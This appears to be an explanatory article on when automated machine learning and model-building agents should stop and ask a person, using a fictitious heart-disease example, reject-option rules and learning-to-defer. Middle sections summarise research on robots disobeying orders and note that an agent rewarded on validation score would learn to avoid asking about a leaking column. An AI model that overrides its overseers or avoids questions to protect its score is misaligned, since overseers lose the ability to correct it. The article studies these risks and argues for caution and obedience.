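# When automated machine learning should defer to a human: deferral, transparency, override and trust

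## How automated model building works and where people enter it

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that searches over ways of building a machine-learning model and returns the best one it finds. A machine-learning model is a prediction rule that a program derives from past examples. Building one requires deciding how to fill gaps in the data, which columns to keep or combine, which learning algorithm to run and how to set its hyperparameters, the settings that stay fixed during training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. A complete set of these choices is called a pipeline. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues observed in *Auto-WEKA* (2012) that many users pick an algorithm by its reputation and leave the settings at their defaults. The result can be far worse than the best available pipeline. AutoML instead tries different pipelines and measures how well they perform.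 People still make some of the choices, which raises the question of deferral, or when the software should stop and hand a decision to a person.

### Eight pipelines for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to predict heart disease. Its table has 303 rows, one per patient, and 13 columns of basic medical facts, including age, blood pressure and a medication code. A further column, the target, holds 1 for patients with heart disease and 0 for the rest. The table's size and target match those of a public dataset that 30 professional data scientists used to build models in *AutoDS* (Wang, Andres and colleagues, 2021). The medication code, the pipelines and the scores below are fictitious.

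A data scientist uploads the table, names the target column and asks for the most accurate model. The system sets aside 63 patients and divides the other 240 into five groups of 48, called folds. It trains each pipeline five times, each time on four folds, and counts the correct predictions on the fold left out. The average over the five rounds is the validation score. The system tries two algorithms: logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, and boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each algorithm runs in four versions, with and without tuned hyperparameters and with and without new features, which are extra columns computed from the existing ones. The system then ranks the pipelines by validation score on a leaderboard.

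| Rank | Pipeline | Algorithm | Steps beyond the defaults | Correct out of 240 | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P8 | Boosted trees | New features, tuning | 204 | 85.0% |
| 2 | P4 | Logistic regression | New features, tuning | 202 | 84.2% |
| 3 | P6 | Boosted trees | Tuning | 201 | 83.8% |
| 4 | P3 | Logistic regression | New features | 200 | 83.3% |
| 5 | P7 | Boosted trees | New features | 199 | 82.9% |
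| 6 | P2 | Logistic regression | Tuning | 198 | 82.5% |
| 7 | P1 | Logistic regression | None | 195 | 81.3% |
| 8 | P5 | Boosted trees | None | 192 | 80.0% |

P8 leads P4 by two patients. On the 63 patients set aside at the start, P8 gets 51 right, a test score of 81.0%. Some drop from the validation score is normal, because the search picked P8 for that score and luck may have helped raise it. The test score is also rough, because each patient moves it by 1.6 points.

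### The search problem

Thornton and colleagues gave this kind of search its standard form. They named it the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, CASH for short:

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)}\in\mathcal{A},\;\lambda\in\Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

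Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ the set of permitted hyperparameter settings for algorithm $A^{(j)}$, and $k$ the number of folds. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly an algorithm with settings $\lambda$ performs on validation fold $i$ after training on the other folds. The task is to find the algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss. In the hospital, $k$ is 5 and the loss is the share of wrong predictions, so P8, with 36 errors in 240, has an average loss of 0.150. *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019) extends the definition to pipelines with several steps by giving each step its own algorithm and settings.

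Eight candidates are few enough to try one by one, but Auto-WEKA had 39 classification algorithms to choose from, most with settings of their own, plus methods for selecting features. It treated the choice of algorithm as a top-level hyperparameter, with other settings applying only if the search had chosen the algorithm they belong to. Tree depth, for example, matters only if the search has chosen trees. This allows one search procedure to cover the whole space.

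That procedure is a loop in which a fast statistical model uses the results so far to predict the loss of untried configurations. The search picks one with a high expected improvement over the best loss yet found, trains and scores it, and updates the statistical model with the result. Suppose the best loss is 0.150. If the statistical model predicts 0.145 with certainty for one candidate, the expected improvement is 0.005. For another, it predicts 0.130 or 0.170 with equal probability. The worse outcome counts as zero improvement because the search would keep its current best configuration, so the expected improvement is half of 0.020, or 0.010, and the search tries this second candidate. One of the two search methods in Auto-WEKA also draws every second configuration at random, in case the statistical model is misleading, and can drop a poor configuration after a single fold.

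The search stops only when its time budget runs out, then returns the configuration with the lowest loss. It doesn't pause for human input at any step. People choose the target, the data, the metric, the search space and the budget beforehand. The search space and budget limit how good the result can be. The hospital gets the best of eight pipelines built on two algorithms, and a better one may exist outside that set. Errors in the target, data or metric are harder to see because they change what the scores mean.

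The accuracy metric treats a missed case of heart disease and a false alarm as equally bad. P8's 36 errors might be 22 missed patients and 14 false alarms, and P4's 38 errors might be 15 missed patients and 23 false alarms. If the hospital considers a missed patient twice as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 58 for P8 and 53 for P4, so P4 is the better choice even though the leaderboard ranks P8 higher. The data can also mislead. Staff may enter the medication code only after the diagnosis, in which case the code partly reveals the diagnosis, a problem called leakage. Every pipeline that uses the code then scores too well in validation and on the 63 test patients, whose rows also contain it, and does worse on a new patient whose code is still blank. The target can be wrong without the scores showing it, for instance if the column records what a doctor suspected at admission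 but the hospital wants to know who turned out to be ill.

More searching cannot fix such mistakes, because the search takes all three inputs as given. Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* that a user who receives a finished pipeline must still understand what the software did and judge whether the result is valid for the task.

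### From Auto-WEKA to agents that write code

Auto-WEKA searched the algorithms of WEKA, an open-source collection. Auto-sklearn followed in 2015 with the same kind of search. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) recounts that it added a warm start from experience with earlier datasets and a final ensemble that combines several of the models found. Google released its AutoML product in 2018, and the companies H2O and DataRobot sold their own. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) aimed at "truly hands-free AutoML" and reported better results after ten minutes than version 1.0 reached in an hour. Agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came next. Early ones such as AutoKaggle broke a task into subtasks, wrote code for each, ran it and revised it based on the results. According to *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026),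 classical AutoML chooses among options that people wrote, whereas an agent can in principle implement any algorithm. The paper adds that the classical systems often fail to beat simple baselines when data are scarce, as they are in a table of 303 patients.

*AgentX* (2026) sorts the newer systems into three levels. In pipeline automation, people still specify the task, the objective and most of the procedure. Engineering agents try to improve a given metric by changing code, running experiments and choosing their next action from the results. Research agents must also weigh novelty and evidence. AutoResearchClaw, cited in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), is at the far end of this range and, according to its title, covers the whole path from idea to paper.

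The degree of automation varies in 2026. *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026) describes growing adoption in large enterprises and a range of uses: some engineers assemble components that a language model suggests, some tools automate a single stage such as feature engineering, and some agents take a task in plain language and deliver a validated pipeline. A fully autonomous agent typically profiles the data, generates candidate pipelines and then refines particular stages. In a vendor announcement, *Automate the Path from Data to Predictive Insights with Agentic ML* (2026), Snowflake says that First National Bank of Omaha builds forecasting and anomaly-detection models with such a tool. NVIDIA reports in *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026) that three agents wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments on the way to first place in a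 machine-learning competition on Kaggle.

Two accounts from people who work with these agents both make delegation depend on checking the agents' work. Linacre, a data scientist with over a decade in the profession, reports in *Data Science in the Age of AI* (2026) that he has barely written a line of code in the past year. He puts his effort into giving agents a way to test their own work, and he delegates larger tasks when the tests are stronger. Probabl's *The path toward Data Scientist Agents that enterprises can trust in production* accepts agents for coding but warns against delegating a whole project and trusting the outcome blindly, because the agents still lack sound method and statistical thinking.

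A person needs to do little during a run, as an experiment by Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) shows. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, they gave their own agent one continuous 24-hour coding session per task, on tasks from past Kaggle competitions. With the language model GLM 5.2, the agent reached medal level in 62.5% of the competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the more elaborate systems they ran on the same hardware with the same model. They concede that they may have tuned their agent more carefully than its rivals, so the size of its lead is less certain than the finding that a simple session is enough for strong results.

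Of the five things the hospital's data scientist fixed, the competition supplied the target, the data and the metric, and the experimenters set the budget. The search space was open, so the agent could write any code it liked. Whenever it ended a turn, the surrounding program prompted it to continue. The submission that counted was still the one with the best validation score, by the agent's own assessment, and on average it ranked about 1.9 percentile points below the best the agent had produced. In a hospital, nobody has prepared the target, the data and the metric as carefully as a competition organiser does, so an equally skilled agent starts at a disadvantage.

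### Referring a patient, referring a design decision

Deferral has two meanings in machine learning, which people easily confuse. The first is deferral by a finished model. If the hospital puts P8 into service and it gives a patient a 0.52 probability of heart disease, which is too close to even to be useful, the software passes the case to a cardiologist. The second is deferral by the system that builds the model. During the search, that system finds the medication code among the columns, cannot determine from the table when staff enter it, and asks the data scientist whether to use it.

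The cardiologist settles one patient's case, but the data scientist's answer changes the prediction for every patient the model scores. Cases like the cardiologist's also recur, so the hospital can compare hundreds of referrals with later diagnoses and adjust the rule for making them. The question about the medication code comes up only once in the project, and later events may not show who was right. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction in *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* They point out that existing design guidelines serve end users such as doctors, who see one input and one prediction, whereas an AutoML run can produce hundreds of models and is harder to interpret and control.

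Deferral in automated model building means that the AutoML system asks the data scientist a question. This is a separate problem from when the finished model should refer a patient to a cardiologist, and a good rule for referring patients cannot be used to decide when an AutoML system should stop and ask. The two problems overlap only in setting the referral rule. Someone has to decide how close to 50% a probability must be before the finished model calls the cardiologist, and the AutoML system could refer that design decision to a person.

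After the user uploads data, AutoDS, the system in the study with the heart-disease data, suggests a task configuration, such as classification (predicting a category) or regression (predicting a number). The user approves or adjusts it before the search starts.

### Trust and reliance

When a system hands a decision or a finished model to a person, the person's trust and reliance can differ. Trust is the confidence they say they have in the system or its models, while reliance is whether they accept, change or reject the output. A data scientist may doubt P8 but deploy it anyway because the deadline is tomorrow. Reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

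| | The person accepts P8 | The person rejects P8 |
|---|---|---|
| P8 is a sound choice | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| P8 is a poor choice | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A single overall rate of correct decisions hides the difference between accepting a bad pipeline and rejecting a good one. If nine of ten AutoML runs recommend a sound pipeline, a user who accepts all ten unread is right nine times. A user who examines each one, catches the bad pipeline and wrongly rejects two good ones is right eight times. The first user has the higher overall rate, but only the second has kept a bad model away from patients. To find out whether people can tell good output from bad, a study has to include bad output and count decisions about it separately.

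People can also have less trust in better models. In Wang and colleagues' AutoDS experiment, the models built with the tool were better on average than those built by hand (0.919 against 0.899 on a scale where 1 means that the model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one). Yet the tool's users rated their confidence in deploying their model at 2.4 out of 5, while those who built theirs by hand rated it at 3.3. The experiment measured trust but not reliance, since nobody put a model into service.

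### Levels of automation

A project can automate some parts of its work more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work of any automated system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system may therefore gather and analyse data without help and still leave the decision to a person.

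For AutoML, Wang and colleagues replaced the four functions with ten stages of a data-science project, from gathering requirements to using the model in decisions. They also reduced an older ten-level scale to five. At L0 a person does the work, and at L1 the person directs the automation. At L2 the system makes suggestions and the person directs, at L3 the system directs, and L4 is full automation. The hospital could define its target at L0, engineer features at L2 and run the search at L4. The practitioners Wang and colleagues surveyed also wanted different levels at different stages.

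On this scale, a deferral is a temporary drop to a lower level. The search runs at L4 until it reaches the medication code. It drops to L2 for that one question, where the system suggests an answer and a person must approve it, then returns to L4 once it has the answer. A checkpoint is a similar drop planned before the run begins, at a fixed point where the system always waits for a person.

A weakness of the scale is that it treats automation as one continuum from manual to automatic, which Detjen and colleagues argue against. A system may search, recommend a method, generate code, draw the alternatives or guide the user through a choice, and each form of help affects what the user controls and learns in a different way. For example, two systems can both be at L2 for the medication code, but one displays "Drop this column?" with a button, while the other lists when staff entered the code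 for each patient, next to the date of the diagnosis. Only the second gives the user information for judging whether to drop the column.

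## When asking a person is worth the cost

A question from an AutoML system interrupts the data scientist's other work and may leave the run idle until they answer. *LHAW* (2026), a collection of deliberately incomplete tasks for testing agents, adds that users lose trust in a system that asks too often. It proposes that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks, and otherwise carry on. The hard part is estimating that value, which depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and whether the person would do better.

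### Chow's reject option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input, meaning give no answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of $c$. If the most likely answer is right with probability $p$, giving it has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the system should reject when $1-p$ is at least $c$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule equivalently as rejecting when the highest class probability is at most $1-c$.

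If a wrong prediction in the hospital costs 100 and a cardiologist's review costs 8, then $c$ is 0.08. The software refers every patient to the cardiologist unless "ill" or "healthy" has a probability above 0.92. It therefore refers the patient at 0.52, but not a patient at 0.95, because the expected cost of predicting for that patient is 5, which is less than the cost of a review.

If some errors are worse than others, the system compares the expected loss of its best answer with the loss from rejecting the case, as in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). Suppose a missed patient counts as a loss of 200, a false alarm as 100 and a human review as 8. For someone with a 5% chance of heart disease, the best answer is still "healthy", but its expected loss is 10, so a review is better.

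The rule depends on the probabilities being correct. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of cases in which they may not be enough. In ambiguous cases, the model cannot determine the right answer from the available columns, for example because ill and healthy patients have similar values. In novel cases, the input differs too much from the training data for the model's output to be reliable, and the software has to measure that difference separately. Design decisions are often novel in this sense. For example, an AutoML system may have processed a thousand tables without encountering a medication code that staff enter after the diagnosis.

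### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Chow's system has two options, to answer or to reject. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) considers software that can act, ask or do nothing. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz gave each combination of the program's action and the user's wish a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utility of each option is then a linear function of the probability, and the program picks the option with the highest expected utility. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar window and less useful than a wanted one, so the program does nothing when the probability is below a lower threshold, asks when it is between the two thresholds, and acts when it is above the upper one.

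The same method applies to the medication code. Let $q$ be the probability that the code leaks the diagnosis. Keeping a leaking column incurs a loss of 100, dropping a harmless one incurs a loss of 20 through lower accuracy, and asking a question that always gets a correct answer incurs a loss of 8. The expected loss is $100q$ for keeping the column and $20(1-q)$ for dropping it. The system should keep the column if $q$ is below 0.08, drop it if $q$ is above 0.60, and ask a person if $q$ is between those values.

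A safe default can replace a question when applying it unnecessarily does little harm. If dropping a harmless column cost only 5, for example, the system should never ask. It would keep the column when $q$ is below about 0.05 and drop it otherwise, and its expected cost would stay below 5.

Horvitz's thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Doing nothing does more harm when a user who needs help is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. LookOut also let users set the thresholds directly, and Horvitz points out that doing so implicitly puts a value on the outcomes. For example, a data scientist who tells an AutoML system to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure, and who expects to answer correctly every time, is implicitly treating a question as one tenth as bad as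 an error.

### Experts who make mistakes

Chow's fixed penalty for rejection does not account for mistakes by the person who receives the case, such as a cardiologist who misjudges a referred patient. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this penalty with the loss from the expert's own decision and called the method learning to defer. They prove that it reduces to ordinary rejection if the expert's loss is the same in every case. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. An ordinary reject option would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should predict despite its uncertainty. In their experiments, systems that learned to defer became more accurate or fairer, though the experts were simulated and the data partly synthetic.

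*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the optimal rule when all errors are penalized equally, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The loss can also include a penalty for the expert's time, as in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), where the loss for deferring is a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed amount.

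They also show why training the model first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can be a mistake. In their example, a simple model cannot fit two groups of cases at once, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone to fit both groups fits neither. It would do better to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Similarly, the pipeline at the top of the hospital's leaderboard may not be the one that works best alongside a cardiologist.

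### The rule for one design decision

The same arithmetic applies when an AutoML system considers asking about a design decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's choice is right, $L$ the loss from an error and $c$ the cost of asking, including any delay. The person sees the system's choice and may change it. Let $h$ be the chance that the person corrects the choice if it is wrong, and $s$ the chance that the person spoils it if it is right. Proceeding without a question has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Asking costs

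$$c+(1-p)(1-h)L+p\,s\,L,$$

which is the price of the question plus the errors that the person misses and those that the person introduces. Asking is cheaper when the errors it removes are worth more than the question and the new errors together, or $(1-p)hL > c+p\,s\,L$. Solving for $p$ gives the rule: ask when

$$p<\frac{Lh-c}{L(h+s)}.$$

Suppose a wrong decision about the medication code carries a loss of 100 and asking a question carries a loss of 8. The data scientist corrects three in four wrong choices and changes one in twenty right choices to wrong ones. The system should then ask when its confidence in its choice is below $(75-8)/80$, or 0.8375. If the data scientist never made mistakes, the threshold would be 0.92, the same as Chow's.

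| Case | L | c | h | s | Ask when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.8375 |
| Perfect expert | 100 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Question costs twice as much | 100 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.7375 |
| Weaker expert | 100 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Small stakes | 20 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.4375 |
| Large stakes | 1,000 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.9275 |

If an error costs less than $c/h$, about 10.7 in the starting case, the system should proceed without asking even when it is certainly wrong. However large the stakes, the threshold stays below $h/(h+s)$, here 0.9375. Above that level, the person would spoil more right choices than they would correct wrong ones, so high stakes alone don't justify a review.

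The formula takes $p$ as known, but a real system has only an estimate of it. Suppose a system estimates its probability of being right at 0.95 when the true value is 0.70. It calculates an expected cost of 5 for proceeding and 14 for asking, so it proceeds. The true expected costs are 30 for proceeding and 19 for asking. The 19 consists of 8 for the question, 7.5 for errors the person misses and 3.5 for correct choices the person changes to wrong ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* makes the general point that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

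*Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class. An AutoML system could likewise use a stricter threshold for the kinds of decisions where its estimates have been poor.

Too little confidence also raises costs, because the system asks questions it doesn't need to. A system that reports a confidence of 0.70 when the true figure is 0.95 asks at a cost of 14, when proceeding would have cost 5. This error is easier to notice than overconfidence, since the data scientist sees the needless questions and can complain about them, but nobody sees the questions an overconfident system failed to ask.

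### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. In their game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$. The robot wants to maximise that value but is unsure what it is. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. The person knows $U$. A rational person lets the robot go ahead if $U$ is positive and switches it off if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth

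$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The right-hand side is the value of acting or stopping, whichever is higher. Either one commits the robot to the same choice for every possible $U$, while the person picks the better choice for each $U$. Waiting for the person is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative.

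Suppose a model-building agent is deciding whether to deploy a retrained model. It assigns probability 0.7 to deployment being worth +10 and probability 0.3 to it being worth −20. Deploying the model without asking has an expected value of $7-6=1$, and not deploying it has a value of 0. Waiting for a rational person to decide has an expected value of 7, because the person approves the model if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

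If the person errs as in the starting case above, blocking a good model 5% of the time and letting a bad one through 25% of the time, waiting is worth $6.65-1.5=5.15$, still 4.15 more than acting. The game doesn't count the value of the person's time, so the agent should ask only if that time is worth no more than 4.15. If the person errs equally often in both directions, waiting is better than acting as long as the error rate is below 6/13, or about 46%.

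These error rates are fixed, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their model the person lets the action go ahead with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta=10$, the person allows the good model 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 4.4. We would need data to know whether reviewers of machine-learning models also err less when more is at stake.

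The advantage of waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If it puts the chance of a good model at 0.98, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting for the same fallible person only 9.21. A completely certain agent gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person might decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct", while one with too little confidence will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person of limited rationality and similarly finds that the system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

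Deferring to a person seems less worthwhile when their instructions are unreliable. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what the person wants and may disobey. The paper proves that always obeying is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better by ignoring some orders, and the less rational the person is, the more the robot gains from this in the long run.

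The proof requires the robot's model to include everything the person cares about. In simulations where the model left some of these things out, the robots obeyed too little and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm and made the robots obey more. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest having the robot obey several early orders and check how often its model could have explained them. If the model often could not, it is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

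The hospital's leaderboard illustrates the missing-feature problem. If the system models the hospital's preferences using only accuracy, no weight on accuracy makes P4 the best of the eight pipelines, so an instruction to use P4 looks like a mistake. Once the system also counts missed patients, the instruction makes sense, because P4 misses fewer. An AutoML system with a short list of metrics should therefore accept the data scientist's answer even when it lowers the score.

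### Uncertainty about the search and about the objective

In AutoML, there can be uncertainty about which pipeline scores best, or about whether the score measures what the user wants. The off-switch game is about uncertainty over the objective. The statistical model that guides the search estimates only the uncertainty about which pipeline scores best, because the definition of loss is fixed in advance.

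People can help much more with the objective than with the search. P8 leads P4 by two patients out of 240, so it is uncertain which is more accurate on new patients, and a data scientist looking at the same leaderboard can hardly tell either. If $h$ is only 0.10, with the other values as in the starting case, the system should ask only when $p$ is below 0.13, and choosing between two pipelines at random already gives a $p$ of 0.5. Asking would therefore not help with this choice, though more validation data would. Validation data can't show whether a missed patient is worse than a false alarm, but the hospital's doctors can answer that in a sentence.

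The distinction also explains how a competent system can be as overconfident as the one above. Suppose that, after further tests, the system assigns a 95% probability to P8 being the most accurate pipeline, but there is only a 74% chance that accuracy is the right metric. If P8 is a poor choice under any other metric, the probability that it is the right choice is $0.95\times0.74$, or about 0.70. The system still reports 0.95, which may be perfectly calibrated as the probability that P8 is the most accurate pipeline but leaves out the uncertainty about the metric.

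Leakage can make this worse because it inflates the scores a system uses to evaluate its choices, so the system reports higher confidence in cases where it should ask a person. A threshold on reported confidence cannot catch these cases, so the system needs other warning signs, such as a score that is implausibly high for the task.

### Decisions that depend on one another

The rule treats each decision separately, but a pipeline makes a chain of decisions. Suppose a system makes ten independent decisions, each with a 0.95 probability of being right, and a single error ruins the model, for a loss of 100. Each probability is above 0.92, the threshold below which the system would ask a perfect expert, so it never asks. The chance that all ten decisions are right is about 60%, so the expected loss is about 40.

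Asking a perfect expert about one of the ten decisions costs 8 but lowers the expected loss by only about 3, because the other nine can still go wrong. A single review of the whole pipeline is more promising. If the reviewer catches a flawed pipeline 75% of the time and spoils a sound one 5% of the time, the review saves about 27 before its own cost. It would probably take longer than one question, and the reviewer might miss more when checking ten decisions than when checking one, but the saving is large enough to allow for both. A rule that checks decisions one at a time would miss the benefit of reviewing them together.

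An early error also affects the work built on it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a run. They took 84 tool-use, office-work and code-repair tasks with a piece of information removed, and supplied the missing piece after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts at a tool-use task succeeded.

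| Missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (what to deliver) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input (which data to use) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% points of the run. Information about the input helped less to begin with, and its value declined more slowly. The figures for each kind of information come from 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little. On the code-repair tasks, supplying a missing constraint at 90% still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, so Gulati and colleagues overstate their findings when they say that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none.

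They attribute the decline to commitment, because an answer can only improve work that doesn't already depend on a wrong assumption. Suppose that, in the starting case, half the benefit of a correction is gone by the middle of the run. The effective $h$ then falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and the threshold from 0.84 to 0.69, so a system that is right with probability 0.70 should ask at the start but proceed without asking at the middle. In model building, a late correction often loses less of its benefit than this, because a system can repeat a search. If the data scientist rejects the medication code after the hospital's search has finished, the system has to repeat up to 40 short training rounds. But an agent that has spent 24 hours on code built around the column may need another day to redo it after the same answer.

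The agents in the study didn't ask questions at the right time on their own. Over 100 office-work sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced these and may behave differently. In model building, the results are a reason to settle the target and the metric before the search begins, however confident the system is.

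### Learning when to ask

An agent may be able to find an answer without asking a person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. At each step an agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or ask the person. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the hospital's documentation records when staff enter the medication code, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the entry if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the entry doesn't exist. At some point asking the person becomes a better choice than searching again.

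An agent's own uncertainty is not enough to decide when it should ask a person. An agent with other work to do may gain by asking earlier, since it can build features from the other 12 columns while it waits. Each question also delays the answers to other agents' questions, so the best order depends on everything in the queue. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know the relevant probabilities, so the results are more about timing and workload than judgement.

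In other work, the agent learns from experience whether to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions in which an AI either acts or asks, and the incentive to ask comes from rewards that it learns. The choice of reward would be critical in AutoML. If the reward were the validation score, an agent would learn not to ask about the medication code, because an honest answer would lead to the column being removed and lower the score. Gulati and colleagues cite several recent systems that learn whether to ask, and object that all of them treat information as equally useful at every point in a run.

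Mozannar and Sontag's learning method also needs training cases for which both the expert's decision and the right answer are known. Design decisions provide few such cases, unlike patient referrals. If the system errs once in ten decisions, a person must review about 200 decisions with known outcomes to give a team 20 wrong choices from which to estimate $h$. Even then, an observed rate of 0.75 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.56 to 0.94.

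A rough guess about the person is good enough for many decisions, because the threshold moves only from 0.79 to 0.87 across that range. Errors in $p$ are more serious, because a system that reports 0.95 when the truth is 0.70 makes the wrong choice at every threshold between 0.79 and 0.87.

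## Measurements that should trigger a deferral or be reported

An AutoML system that judges its choices by misleading scores will ask for human help at the wrong times, so it also needs measurements that can show when those scores are misleading. If it finds a fault, it can repair it, report it and continue, or stop and ask. Repair makes sense if the fault has an accepted fix that doesn't change the task. The system should stop and ask if the right response depends on facts that aren't in the data.

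### Leakage checks

Leakage distorts most other measurements, so a system should check for it first. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage as any spurious relationship between the predictors and the target that comes from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. They found 20 papers that documented errors in 17 scientific fields. Leakage appeared in every one, and the errors affected 329 studies. The journal version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, puts the number of affected studies at 294. The project's Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, keeps a running list, which had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

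These figures count known errors and don't give an error rate, because the papers were not a representative sample. Most of the reviews also looked only at the text of the studies, so they would have missed errors in the code. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a November 2025 review of research on cancer biomarkers, describes leakage as a recurring problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. The last column of the table adds what an AutoML system could do about each.

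| Type of leakage | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test data | The model's score comes from its own training rows | Repair: hold rows back |
| Joint preparation | Averages over all rows fill the gaps in the training rows | Repair: prepare the data separately in each fold |
| Joint feature selection | The test rows help decide which columns to keep | Repair: select columns separately in each fold |
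| Duplicates | The same row is in the training and the test data | Repair exact copies, report near-copies |
| Illegitimate feature | Drugs for high blood pressure help predict high blood pressure | Ask |
| Data from the future | Test rows are older than training rows | Repair if there is a date column, otherwise ask |
| Related rows | Images of one patient's tissue are in both sets | Repair if there is a patient number, otherwise ask |
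| Biased test sample | A study of autism leaves out borderline cases | Ask |

Classical AutoML software controls the order of the steps, so it can prevent every run from preparing the training and test data together or selecting features using both. A model-building agent that writes its own code may fill in missing values before it splits the data, so its work has to be checked for this.

An automatic repair can also remove information that another check needs. Dataiku's *How does the AutoML tool automatically select or reject features* explains that the company's software by default rejects text categories that look like identifiers, for example because every value is unique, and that the user can reverse the decision. A patient number is useless as a predictor, but if some patients have several rows, it is the only column that shows which rows belong together. The system should therefore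 use it to split the data before dropping it.

To look for columns like the medication code, the system can train a small model on each column alone. If the code alone predicts 200 of the hospital's 240 patients correctly and the next-best column predicts 170, the code is suspicious, though a good blood test could stand out in the same way. The system can then retrain P8 without the code. If P8 drops from 204 correct predictions to 190, the system can tell the data scientist that removing the code means 14 fewer correct predictions.

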